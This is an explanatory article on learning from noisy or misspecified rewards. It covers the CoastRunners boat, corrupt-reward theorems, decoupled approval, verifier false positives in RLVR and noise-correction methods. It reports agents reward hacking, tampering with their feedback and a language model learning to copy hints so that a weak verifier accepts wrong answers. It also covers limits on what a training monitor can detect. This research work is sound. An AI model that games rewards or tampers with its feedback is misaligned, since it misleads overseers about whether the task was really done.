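# Learning good policies from noisy or misspecified rewards without hand-designed reward shaping

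## How a reward signal teaches a policy, and the ways it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves at a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (such as a game, a simulated car or a conversation), receives a number called the reward in response, and adjusts itself to make higher rewards more likely.

The true reward, a score that expresses exactly what the designers want, is usually unavailable during training. The learner instead gets an observed reward, which may come from a sensor, a game's points counter, a human rater or a checking program, and may be noisy, biased or unrelated to the task. People usually correct for this by adding reward terms by hand and adjusting them until the agent behaves as intended. That work is slow and introduces new mistakes, so much research looks for ways to learn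 the intended behaviour without it.

### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) gives one of the clearest examples of the problem, an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game's score, however, rises when a boat hits targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim well enough. The agent ended up in an isolated lagoon, turning in a large circle and knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

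The score was a proxy reward, meaning an observed reward that stands in for the true reward and differs from it systematically. The agent was reward hacking, which means scoring high on the proxy while doing badly on the true reward. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute such cases to the way people specify the task, since the learning algorithm does what it should. They also point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so getting the specification right matters more as algorithms improve. In this case, a poorer algorithm might have raced better because it missed the lagoon.

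### From rewards to a policy

At each moment, the state consists of the boat's position, speed and heading, and the positions of targets and other boats. The agent picks an action, such as turning left or opening the throttle. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick, usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward, and the cycle repeats until the episode (here, one race) ends.

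A single reward is a poor guide, because an action can cost something now and pay off later. The learner therefore aims at the return, which adds up all rewards from time t onward and counts later ones for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, shows its effect in a toy world with a single goal. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 1, the agent has no reason to hurry, since arriving late is worth as much as arriving early. At γ = 0.9, the shortest path is best. For the boat, at γ = 0.99, a target three steps ahead keeps 97 percent of its points, while a finishing bonus of 100 points that is 1,000 steps away is worth less than a hundredth of a point.

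The learner also has to work out how much credit one action deserves. Write V(s) for the return that the policy collects on average from state s, and Q(s, a) for the average return if the agent first takes action a and then carries on as usual. The advantage of the action is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that an action turned out better than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Policy gradient methods let the policy act, estimate the advantage of each action, and shift the network's parameters in the direction that makes the action more probable, in proportion to the advantage. A negative advantage reverses the shift. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the update as the product of a direction in parameter space and a number for how good the outcome was.

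The advantage is computed entirely from the observed reward, so the true reward does not affect the update. Because the advantage is a comparison, only differences in reward matter. If every course of action earns the same return, the policy learns nothing from it, however high the return is.

### Rewards from a checking program

Much current work on faulty rewards concerns language models, where the same vocabulary applies with small changes. The state is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and an episode often lasts a single step, so discounting drops out. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model that predicts which responses people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, replaces the second model with a verifier. This is a program (in later work sometimes another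 model) that checks, for instance, whether the final answer to a maths problem matches an answer key, and issues 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. To turn these ones and zeros into advantages, many projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO needs no separate network to estimate V. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in the original work, and compares each with the rest:

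Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If it accepts all eight or none, the answers all score the same and the prompt contributes no update. If it accepts exactly one, that answer gets about 2.6. This larger advantage helps when the answer is the one correct solution to a hard problem, but it also reinforces a wrong answer more strongly if the verifier accepted it by mistake.

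Many recipes also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically the model as it was before this training. Lambert notes that many set-ups for training reasoning models now switch this penalty off.

A verifier can reward a wrong answer (a false positive) or deny reward to a right one (a false negative), as when a string-matching program rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, points out that what counts as an error depends on the choice of true reward. If the designers care about valid reasoning, then a correct answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive. *DeepSeekMath* raised the general problem early, noting that existing methods fully trusted the reward signal even though nobody could ensure that it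 was always reliable, especially in extremely complex tasks.

### Four faults, one boat

"Noisy reward" can refer to faults that need quite different remedies. A few hypothetical changes to how CoastRunners scores a race show how these faults differ.

Suppose the game gives one point for crossing the finish line and nothing for anything else. This reward is close to the intended goal, but it is nearly useless at the start of training. A boat with a random policy wanders around the first bend and never finishes, so every race has a return of zero. With all returns equal, every advantage is zero and the policy has no signal to learn from. Murphy treats this problem, called sparse reward, separately from reward hacking because it remains even when the reward is correct.

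Suppose a cheap sensor on the finish line misses one finisher in ten and credits one in twenty of the boats that never arrive. Its errors are random, meaning that, given the true reward, they don't depend on what the agent did. Finishers now receive 0.90 points on average, and the other boats receive 0.05. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.85, but finishing still earns more on average. This gap equals one minus the sum of the two error rates, a quantity that the literature on verifier errors labels J. Because no manoeuvre makes the sensor err more often, the policy can't learn to exploit its errors.

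A sensor that fails in fog makes systematic errors, because they depend on a property of the race. Every boat scores zero in fog, so the policy learns nothing about sailing in it. The policy cannot affect the weather, so the damage is mostly this lost practice. The sensor might instead miss boats that cross the line at a slant. The policy can affect this error, and it may learn to cross straight, which does no harm.

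The lagoon is the bad case because its targets produce an exploitable error, which is a systematic error that rewards bad behaviour the policy can learn to produce. For Gupta and Joshi, an error is exploitable only if the policy can come across its trigger often enough for training to reinforce the behaviour. If a sandbar had closed off the lagoon, the three targets would have been just as poor a measure of racing, but no boat would have learned to circle them.

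Finally, suppose the game tosses a coin after each race and awards a point for heads. This reward is irrelevant, meaning it carries no information about the task. The same is true of a reward from a sensor that is wrong half the time when a boat finishes and half the time when it doesn't. In both cases, boats that finish and boats that circle earn the same on average, so the updates have no consistent direction. The policy may still change, because some races in any one batch earn points by chance and training reinforces whatever happened in them. But if an agent reliably gets better at racing with an irrelevant reward, the improvement must come from something other than information in the reward.

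The real CoastRunners score gave plenty of feedback but had a systematic fault. The finish-line reward matches the intended goal but is far too sparse. Designers often have to choose between these two types of reward.

### Shaping by hand, and what it costs

Reward shaping is an attempt to get the benefits of both. The designer keeps a reward for the final outcome and adds terms for things that seem to lie on the way to it, so that the learner receives r′ = r + F, where F is the shaping term. For the boat, F might include a small payment for each buoy it passes, something for speed, and a deduction for collisions. (The other traditional remedy for sparsity, a curriculum, orders the tasks so that easy ones come first: the boat starts ten metres from the line, then further back.)

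Practitioners shape rewards because agents often fail to learn from a reward that exactly matches the task's true measure of success. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that such a reward is often sparse, and that experts typically replace it with a denser one they find by trial and error. Each term in the denser reward needs a weight, and the weights interact. The experts set the weights, train an agent, watch what it does, then change the weights and train again.

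People still tune reward weights by hand. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) includes a study in which eleven practitioners did this for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. They reviewed clips to learn a domain expert's preferences, above all for touching down on the target pad, and then adjusted the weights to match. Six of them also saw a score for how well the preferences implied by their weights agreed with the expert's. A study of eleven people can't show how common hand-tuning is, but researchers would be unlikely to build tools for it if nobody did it anymore. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020), which proposes a way to automate part of the tuning, describes it as repeated and tedious, and says that errors can enter when a person turns qualitative knowledge into numbers. Most people would agree that a collision is bad, for example, but to set the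 weights they must also decide whether it is as bad as missing two buoys or twenty, which few could do with confidence.

Besides choosing weights badly, designers can overlook how rewards add up. Booth and colleagues observed experts designing rewards and found that they typically judged each combination of state and action on its own. But the learner maximises cumulative reward, so judgements that are sensible individually can together reward absurd behaviour. In the lagoon circuit, for example, a point for hitting a target looks reasonable at every step. The same study found evidence that experts overfit rewards to the learning algorithm they use for tuning, so those rewards may work badly with other algorithms.

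Shaping terms also tend to encode the designer's idea of how to do the task rather than the goal itself. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) makes this criticism of reward functions for self-driving cars. They encourage rules of thumb for good driving, and it is often easy to construct a situation in which following these rules makes the driving worse. Similarly, a boat rewarded for keeping to the middle of the channel has a reason not to overtake. Murphy gives a starker example, in which a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball might learn to touch it and back off repeatedly instead of trying to win.

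Krakovna and colleagues also interpret the boat's targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. The label is slightly loose because, by OpenAI's account, the points were the game's own score and the agent's entire reward, so there was no separate reward for finishing that they could supplement. Added reward terms can still change the best policy in the same way, so a designer cannot assume they are harmless. Potential-based shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but for other added terms the designer needs some other argument that they are safe.

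Hand-tuning gives the learner feedback before its first success and lets designers fix gaps in the reward after they see the agent exploit them. A method that replaces one of these functions may not help with the other. For example, a better exploration strategy would have led the boat to the exploit in the lagoon sooner.

OpenAI's post listed three candidates for the second job. The agent could imitate human players, which works here because the vast majority of people would try to complete the course. A person could judge some of the agent's races, which requires a judge who can tell circling from racing. Or the agent could infer a common-sense reward from many similar games, assuming that this game resembles them. Clark and Amodei warned that this inference could go wrong, for example if an agent learned from racing games that driving off the road matters little and then applied that lesson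 where the stakes are higher. All three proposals add information that the score does not contain, and depend on that information being right. The question for these and every later method is what can replace tuning rewards by hand, and under what assumptions.

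## Why no method works without assumptions about the error

Every method needs some assumption about how the observed reward can go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof of this, based on how well any agent can do on the true reward when it sees only a possibly false one.

### A model of corrupt reward

The cycle of states, actions and rewards has a standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process. Everitt and colleagues split the reward in two. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. A corruption function C turns it into the observed reward:

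R̂(s) = C(s, R(s))

In a corrupt reward Markov decision process, a function C maps the true reward in each state to the reward the agent observes. Where the reward channel works properly, C leaves the reward unchanged. The main example is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The sensor then reads the maximum, so C maps every true reward in the shower to 1. In CoastRunners, C inflates the reward in the lagoon. The model treats software bugs, broken sensors, badly chosen scores and agents that rewire their own sensors alike, because it only describes the difference between true and observed reward in each state.

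They measure performance by regret, which is the true reward that the best policy for a given world would collect over t steps, minus the true reward that the agent's policy collects. Since nobody knows in advance which world the agent will face, they consider a class of possible worlds. A policy's worst-case regret is its highest regret in any of these worlds. A policy here can use the entire history of states and observed rewards to choose the next action, so the term includes every learning algorithm.

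### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Everitt and colleagues proved in their no-free-lunch theorem that every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

To prove it, take any world and build its mirror image. The mirror world has the opposite true reward, 1 − R(s), and a corruption function that undoes the reversal before corrupting the reward as before:

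C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x)

The observed reward in the mirror world is C⁻(s, 1 − R(s)) = C(s, R(s)), the same as in the original world. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both.

At every step, the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. A policy that collects G over t steps in the original therefore collects t − G in the mirror world. Let M be the most that any policy can collect in the original, and m the least. The most that any policy can collect in the mirror world is then t − m, so the policy's two regrets are:

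- in the original world, M − G
- in the mirror world, (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

These two regrets add up to M − m for any policy, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world. Choosing the original world to make M − m as large as possible completes the proof.

The robot might have 100 steps to divide between showering and baking cakes, with a sensor that reads 1 for both. In one possible world, the shower reading is false and showering is worth 0. In a second, the cake reading is false, so baking is worth 0 and the owners want the robot to shower. Always baking gives a regret of 0 in the first world and 100 in the second, and always showering gives the reverse. Splitting the steps evenly gives 50 in each, which is the lowest possible worst-case regret. More practice doesn't help, because the sensor gives the same readings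 in both worlds.

Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection to the true one. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that an assumption has to rule out mirror worlds. For example, the unreliable finish-line sensor has J = 0.85. In its mirror world, the designers want boats not to finish, and the same readings come from a sensor with J = −0.85. Assuming that J is positive excludes that world, and people often make this assumption without noticing.

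The assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true reward is convenient but implausible. Everitt and colleagues point out that all their examples violate it. In the shower example, the observed reward is 1, but the true reward may be near 0.

### An agent that allows for corruption

Everitt and colleagues show that even a cautious agent may fail to learn a good policy when a few sensible restrictions are placed on the very large class of possible worlds.

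They assume that the designers can guarantee that some states are free of corruption, such as those in the lab where they built the robot, and that at most q states elsewhere are corrupt. They also make the environment easy. The agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any state. Good rewards are also common outside the safe states, where at least half of the states have a true reward of at least 1/2, at least nine tenths have at least 1/10, and so on.

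The agent is Bayesian. It starts with a probability for every world in the class, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and chooses actions to maximise the expected true reward. It uses the observed reward only as evidence, so it avoids the shower if the reading there is probably false. In some classes of worlds, its long-run regret per step is still 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states outside the safe set. This is close to the worst possible, since the maximum reward per step is 1.

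The construction behind this needs only two corrupt states. Suppose n states have rewards spaced evenly from 1/n to 1, and the agent can reach any of them in one step. After trying them all, it settles in the state that looks best given its starting probabilities. In a second world, the state it chose is really worth 1/n, and the state with the lowest observed reward is really worth 1. Only those two observed rewards are false, and the agent observes the same rewards as before, so it settles in the same state. If n is 100, it collects 0.01 per step when it could have collected 1.

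This theorem also describes a worst case. A Bayesian agent does well on average if its starting probabilities are about right, and the theorem does not apply to a few very even-handed sets of starting probabilities. But if those probabilities are wrong about which states are corrupt, nothing the agent observes will correct them. Inverse reward design, which also treats a stated reward as evidence, does better by assuming something about how designers choose that reward.

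An agent that simply maximises the observed reward has the same worst-case regret. Everitt and colleagues tested Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q(s, a) and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, on a small grid. One tile had a true reward of 0.9, and a corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. After a million steps, the agent averaged 0.92 in observed reward and 0.009 in true reward. The average true reward was still 0.009 when they added three more good tiles. For agents that have no other source of information, they propose quantilisation, which picks at random among high-reward options instead of always taking the highest.

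### Learning about the shower from the kitchen

In all these failures, the agent learns the shower's reward only by standing in it, where the sensor is broken, so no other reading contradicts the false one. Under decoupled feedback, an agent in one state can receive a reading of another state's reward. For example, the robot might ask a person in the kitchen whether it should be in the shower.

A world with two states, each worth 0 or 1, shows why decoupling helps. Assume that at most one state is corrupt, meaning that readings taken there may be false. In both states, the agent reads that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. If either value were wrong, both states would have produced a false reading, which the assumption rules out, so the agent has identified the true reward. Without decoupling, the agent could read only the value of the state it was in. It would read 0 in state 1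 and 1 in state 2, and either reading could be false, though not both, so three of the four possible reward functions would still fit.

In general, suppose that the agent can reach every state and that at most q states are corrupt. It can learn the whole true reward function if, for every state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- it can observe that state's reward from a state known to be safe
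- it can observe that state's reward from more than 2q different states

A reading from a safe state is correct by assumption. With more than 2q readings, at most q are false, so the true ones all agree and form a majority. Once the agent has collected the readings, it faces an ordinary learning problem, and the Bayesian agent's average regret falls to zero. The proof guarantees that collecting them takes a finite time on average, but its bound grows exponentially with the distance between states, so it gives little indication of practical training times.

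Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the conditions only if there is no corruption. Everitt and colleagues argue that careful human evaluations delivered in the lab can meet the first condition, and that stories about human values can meet the second, because an agent can hear a story about almost any state from almost anywhere. Watching an expert act is a borderline case, since the expert's actions mostly carry information about nearby states. Everitt and colleagues construct an example in which the agent misperceives the human in one state and cannot check from any other state.

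The majority vote works only because the error depends on where the agent takes the reading. A person who is wrong about showers will be wrong about them in every room. Likewise, if the designers' scoring rule overvalues the lagoon's targets, the agent will get the same inflated value when it asks about them from the starting line. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that decoupling fails when the corruption is consistent, and suggest that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions. Decoupling is therefore better suited to broken sensors and tampering than to a badly chosen goal.

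Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, built a training algorithm on this idea. They had in mind agents that can tamper with their feedback, for instance by pressing a button that raises every score. At each step, the policy independently samples two actions, an action a to carry out and an action k to ask about. A supervisor scores k, taking its long-term consequences into account, and the update reinforces only k. If the agent presses the button, the score rises by some amount c, but this bonus goes to whichever action it happened to ask about. The bonus's average contribution to the update is:

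E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)] = 0

Here ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in parameter space that makes k more probable. The average splits into two factors because the policy samples a and k independently. The second factor is zero because the action probabilities add up to 1, so any increase in some is cancelled by decreases in others. On average, the agent therefore learns as if nobody had altered the feedback.

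In a simulated 3D environment, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled ones avoided it and still performed the task well. The proof requires tampering to shift every score by the same amount, so it doesn't cover an agent that can overwrite its feedback entirely or raise only the scores of bad actions.

Another approach is to assume that false rewards look different from true ones. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that the true reward changes gradually between neighbouring states, while corrupt rewards differ sharply from those nearby. Their algorithm marks the states whose observed rewards conflict most with the others until no conflicts remain, then replaces the marked rewards with cautious estimates based on the rest. In two small grid worlds, an ordinary agent trained on the corrupt reward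 got a true reward of 48. The corrected agent got 64, the same as an agent trained on the true reward, but needed about twice as many episodes. The designers also have to supply the measure of distance between states, and a corrupt region whose rewards rose gradually at its edges would not stand out.

### When a verifier accepts wrong answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, make a similar argument for language models. They assume a fixed verifier that produces false positives, which they call accepted errors, but no false negatives. Write p for the share of all responses that the verifier accepts, and h for the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − h), and it changes at the rate:

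(1 − h) × (rate of change of p) − p × (rate of change of h)

Training increases p. Correctness falls at the same time if accepted errors crowd out right answers faster than total acceptance grows.

Even when the verifier gives the same reward to both kinds of answer, h can grow. Suppose a policy chooses among one correct response, one accepted error and one rejected response, with a separate adjustable score for each. Following the reward gradient raises the score of each accepted response in proportion to how often the policy already produces it. If the accepted error starts out more common than the correct response, its score rises faster, and it becomes even more common relative to the correct response.

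In a neural network, the responses share parameters, which complicates this. Moya and colleagues show that h grows exactly when the sum of two terms, which they call hack bias and leakage, is positive. Hack bias is never negative and, other things being equal, increases with h. Leakage measures whether the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. It can be negative, and if it is negative enough, h stops growing.

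They checked this in simulated one-step tasks where the verifier initially accepted two thirds of responses. When 10 percent of the accepted responses were wrong, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout. Changing only the features of the rejected responses could also change whether correctness declined, so the initial share of errors isn't enough to predict the outcome.

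### What the training record leaves open

Moya and colleagues prove that someone monitoring training cannot reliably do any of three things from the training record alone, even if the record is complete and includes every prompt, response, verdict, parameter value and gradient.

The monitor can't reliably detect that accepted errors exist. The verifier gives the same verdicts whether every accepted response is correct or some are wrong, so training makes the same updates and leaves the same record. Any alarm based on that record goes off equally often in either case.

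The monitor can't identify which accepted responses are wrong just from knowing that some are. For any division of the accepted responses into right and wrong, swapping the labels gives another division that also contains errors and produces the same record. Any judgment the monitor makes about whether a particular response is right will therefore be wrong under one of the two divisions.

The same swap rules out what the paper calls selective control, which means making accepted errors less likely without making correct responses less likely. A correction that achieves this under one labelling makes correct responses less likely under the other, without reducing accepted errors. This applies to any correction computed from the record alone, including a KL penalty, which contains no information about which accepted answers are right.

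The swapped labellings serve the same purpose as the mirror worlds, and the result has the same limit. It rules out only guarantees that cover every labelling consistent with the verifier. Someone who understands the task can often tell that a response is wrong by reading it, but they are using knowledge that the verifier's verdicts do not contain.

### Adding audits

An audit provides some of that knowledge by revealing whether a particular accepted response is correct. It plays the same role as a safe state in Everitt and colleagues' condition. Moya and colleagues use audited responses to estimate the direction in parameter space that makes accepted errors more likely, then update the policy in the opposite direction.

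That push might also suppress correct responses, since they share parameters with the errors. Their method, projected audit correction, therefore removes the part of the push that would change the overall acceptance rate. If total acceptance keeps growing as before and accepted errors become rarer, correct responses must become more common. The guarantee requires audits that cover all the errors the policy produces, and a correction strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pull towards them. When auditors check only some of the accepted responses, each error they find gets more weight, for example four times as much if they check a quarter. This gives the right direction on average, although any single update may be off.

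To test the method on a language model, they gave Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, a task with a deliberately weak verifier. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt also contained a hint with the correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and wrong answers. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, using 320 responses in all, with and without audits. These are the averages on test prompts over five runs:

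| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected correction, all accepted responses audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

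With GRPO alone, the verifier's reward became nearly perfect while the model almost stopped solving the task. The same happened with a different initial mixture, where correctness fell from 31.2 to 0.5 percent. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses kept most of the benefit of full auditing, with an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293.

Much of the theory depends on the projection, but it made little difference to the final result. The simpler correction ended slightly ahead at both levels of auditing. But projection helped earlier in training. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0 percent with projection and 65.6 percent without it.

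The setting made hacking unusually easy because the researchers had taught the model to copy the hint before reinforcement learning began. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) adds evidence from a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, trained on flawed verifiers while an exact one scored every response in the background. Training on one over-generous verifier lowered true reward in every replication run, compared with training on the exact verifier, and the loss was statistically significant in most runs. Another over-generous verifier led to worse hacking. A verifier that checked only outcomes did no better than chance at ranking faithful explanations above unfaithful ones.

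Moya and colleagues had exact correctness labels for every audit, which are expensive or unavailable in many real tasks. They also did not compare their corrections with training on the audit labels alone, so it isn't clear how much the flawed verifier contributed once audits were available. If auditors miss the same errors as the verifier, the correction cannot fix them, because the audits also label those answers correct.

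## Random errors in the reward and how to correct for them

Random errors are the easiest fault to tolerate. As with the unreliable finish-line sensor, the agent can still learn as long as J is positive, even if nobody knows which verdicts were wrong.

### What random errors do to the signal

Let r be the true reward of an answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r̃ be the observed reward. Write ρ⁺ for the false positive rate and ρ⁻ for the false negative rate. A wrong answer then earns ρ⁺ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ⁻. One formula covers both cases:

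E[r̃ | r] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r = ρ⁺ + J r

If a verifier rejects 20 percent of right answers and accepts 10 percent of wrong ones, J is 0.7. Right answers get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. If half of the model's answers are right, the overall average is 0.45, and subtracting it leaves average advantages of +0.35 for right answers and −0.35 for wrong ones. These are 0.7 times the +0.5 and −0.5 that a perfect verifier would give. Subtracting the average also removes the constant ρ⁺.

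Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two real verifiers on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language model verifier rejected 16.2 percent of right answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.50.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which random errors change too. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2025) shows that these errors shrink the update to J × σ/σ̃ times its error-free size, where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ̃ that of the observed ones. For the verifier above, this factor is 0.70 when the model gets half its answers right, but 0.45 when it gets 5 percent right and 0.36 when it gets 95 percent right. Random errors keep the observed standard deviation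 high, which removes most of the extra weight that GRPO gives to a rare success on a hard prompt.

### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this weakened signal does over a whole training run. They follow p, the share of the model's answers to one prompt that are wrong, and average out the luck of sampling. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, GRPO without a KL penalty changes p at the rate:

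dp/dt = −η × (J / σ̃(p)) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, and J/σ̃(p) is the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers. The factor p²(1 − p)² is small when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because the update depends on comparing the two. If the model never produces a right answer, p stays at 1 however good the verifier is.

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, wrong answers disappear. If it is negative, they come to dominate. If it is zero, the policy only drifts through random sampling. The size of J affects only the speed, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". At a J of 0.5, training should need roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier.

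To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems, flipping the unit test results at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. The untrained model solved 12.8 percent of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
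| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the prediction at every level of J. The collapse at −0.1 is much faster than the equation predicts for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be because a deteriorating model writes longer answers. The training software gives no reward to answers that exceed the length limit, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

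In the two runs with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to the speed of learning late in training, but their theory predicts that false negatives do more harm at that stage. The share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives, where t is training time, but only in proportion to 1/t with them.

The early part of the same equation explains the result better. When right answers are rare, a verifier that never accepts a wrong one gives almost every answer a reward of zero. The standard deviation is small, so each accepted answer gets a large advantage. A verifier that accepts 70 percent of wrong answers rewards many more wrong answers than right ones. According to the equation, learning at 12.8 percent accuracy is 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives. The two speeds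 are equal at 50 percent accuracy, and above that learning is slower with the false negatives. False positives should therefore slow learning more than false negatives on prompts the model usually fails, and less on prompts it usually solves.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) found the opposite ordering. When two smaller Qwen2.5 models were trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did. That would fit the equation if the models solved most of the problems for much of training, as small models often do on GSM8K, but this explanation is a conjecture.

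### Correcting the reward with a confusion matrix

If someone knows the error rates, they can undo the bias. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, brought this idea into reinforcement learning from work on classifiers trained with mislabelled examples. They replace each observed reward with a substitute whose average equals the true reward:

r̂ = (r̃ − ρ⁺) / J

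With 20 percent false negatives and 10 percent false positives, an observed 1 becomes 0.9/0.7 = 1.286, and an observed 0 becomes −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. The averages then come out right:

- right answer: 0.8 × 1.286 + 0.2 × (−0.143) = 1
- wrong answer: 0.1 × 1.286 + 0.9 × (−0.143) = 0

For rewards with more than two levels, Wang and colleagues use a confusion matrix C. Its entry in row j and column k is the probability of observing level k when the true level is j. If R is the vector of true reward levels, the substitute rewards are the entries of C⁻¹R. With two levels, the determinant of C equals J, so dividing by J is a special case of inverting C.

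Correction matters more with several reward levels than with two, because errors can then change which behaviour looks best. Suppose a sensor reads rewards of 0 and 1 correctly but reports 0 for 60 percent of rewards of 2. A true 2 then averages 0.8 and looks worse than a true 1. The corrected table replaces each observed 2 with 5, which restores the average for a true 2 to 2.

Long tasks are another reason to correct the reward. A sensor that gives a false point on one step in ten adds as much as 0.1 to the average reward per step, so an agent can collect more reward just by prolonging the episode. Subtracting ρ⁺ removes that incentive.

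Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with the substitute rewards converges to the optimal values under the usual conditions on step sizes. The price is variance. Dividing by J enlarges the random part of the reward along with the signal, and their upper bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/J². Applying the formulas to three pairs of error rates shows how quickly this gets expensive:

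| False positives, false negatives | J | Observed 1 counts as | Observed 0 counts as | Standard deviation for a right answer | Factor in the sample bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 1.29 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 2 |
| 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 2.33 | −1 | 1.63 | 11 |
| 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 6 | −4 | 5 | 100 |

In the last row, the difference between right and wrong is still 1, but single rewards have a standard deviation of 5. The variance grows without limit as J approaches zero. Wang and colleagues suggest blending the corrected and observed rewards, which reduces the variance but adds some bias.

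The agent can also estimate the matrix during training. It collects repeated rewards for the same state and action, takes the most common one as the truth, and counts how often the others occur. This works only if the true reward is always the same for a given state and action, because otherwise the agent couldn't distinguish sensor errors from real variation. Corrections of this kind raised a standard policy gradient algorithm's average score on five Atari games by 84.6 percent at an error rate of 10 percent, and by 80.8 percent at 30 percent.

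### Learning the true reward level without the matrix

Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024) avoid the matrix in *The Distributional Reward Critic Architecture for Perturbed-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They divide the range of rewards into intervals and train a classifier, the distributional reward critic, to predict from the state and action the probability that the observed reward falls in each interval. The policy then trains on the most probable interval instead of the observed reward.

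With the verifier from the earlier example, the critic would learn that a right answer earns 1 in 80 percent of cases and a wrong one earns 0 in 90 percent. Taking the more common value for each recovers the correct rewards, 1 and 0, exactly. This method doesn't need the error rates as input, and it doesn't inflate the variance because it doesn't divide by J.

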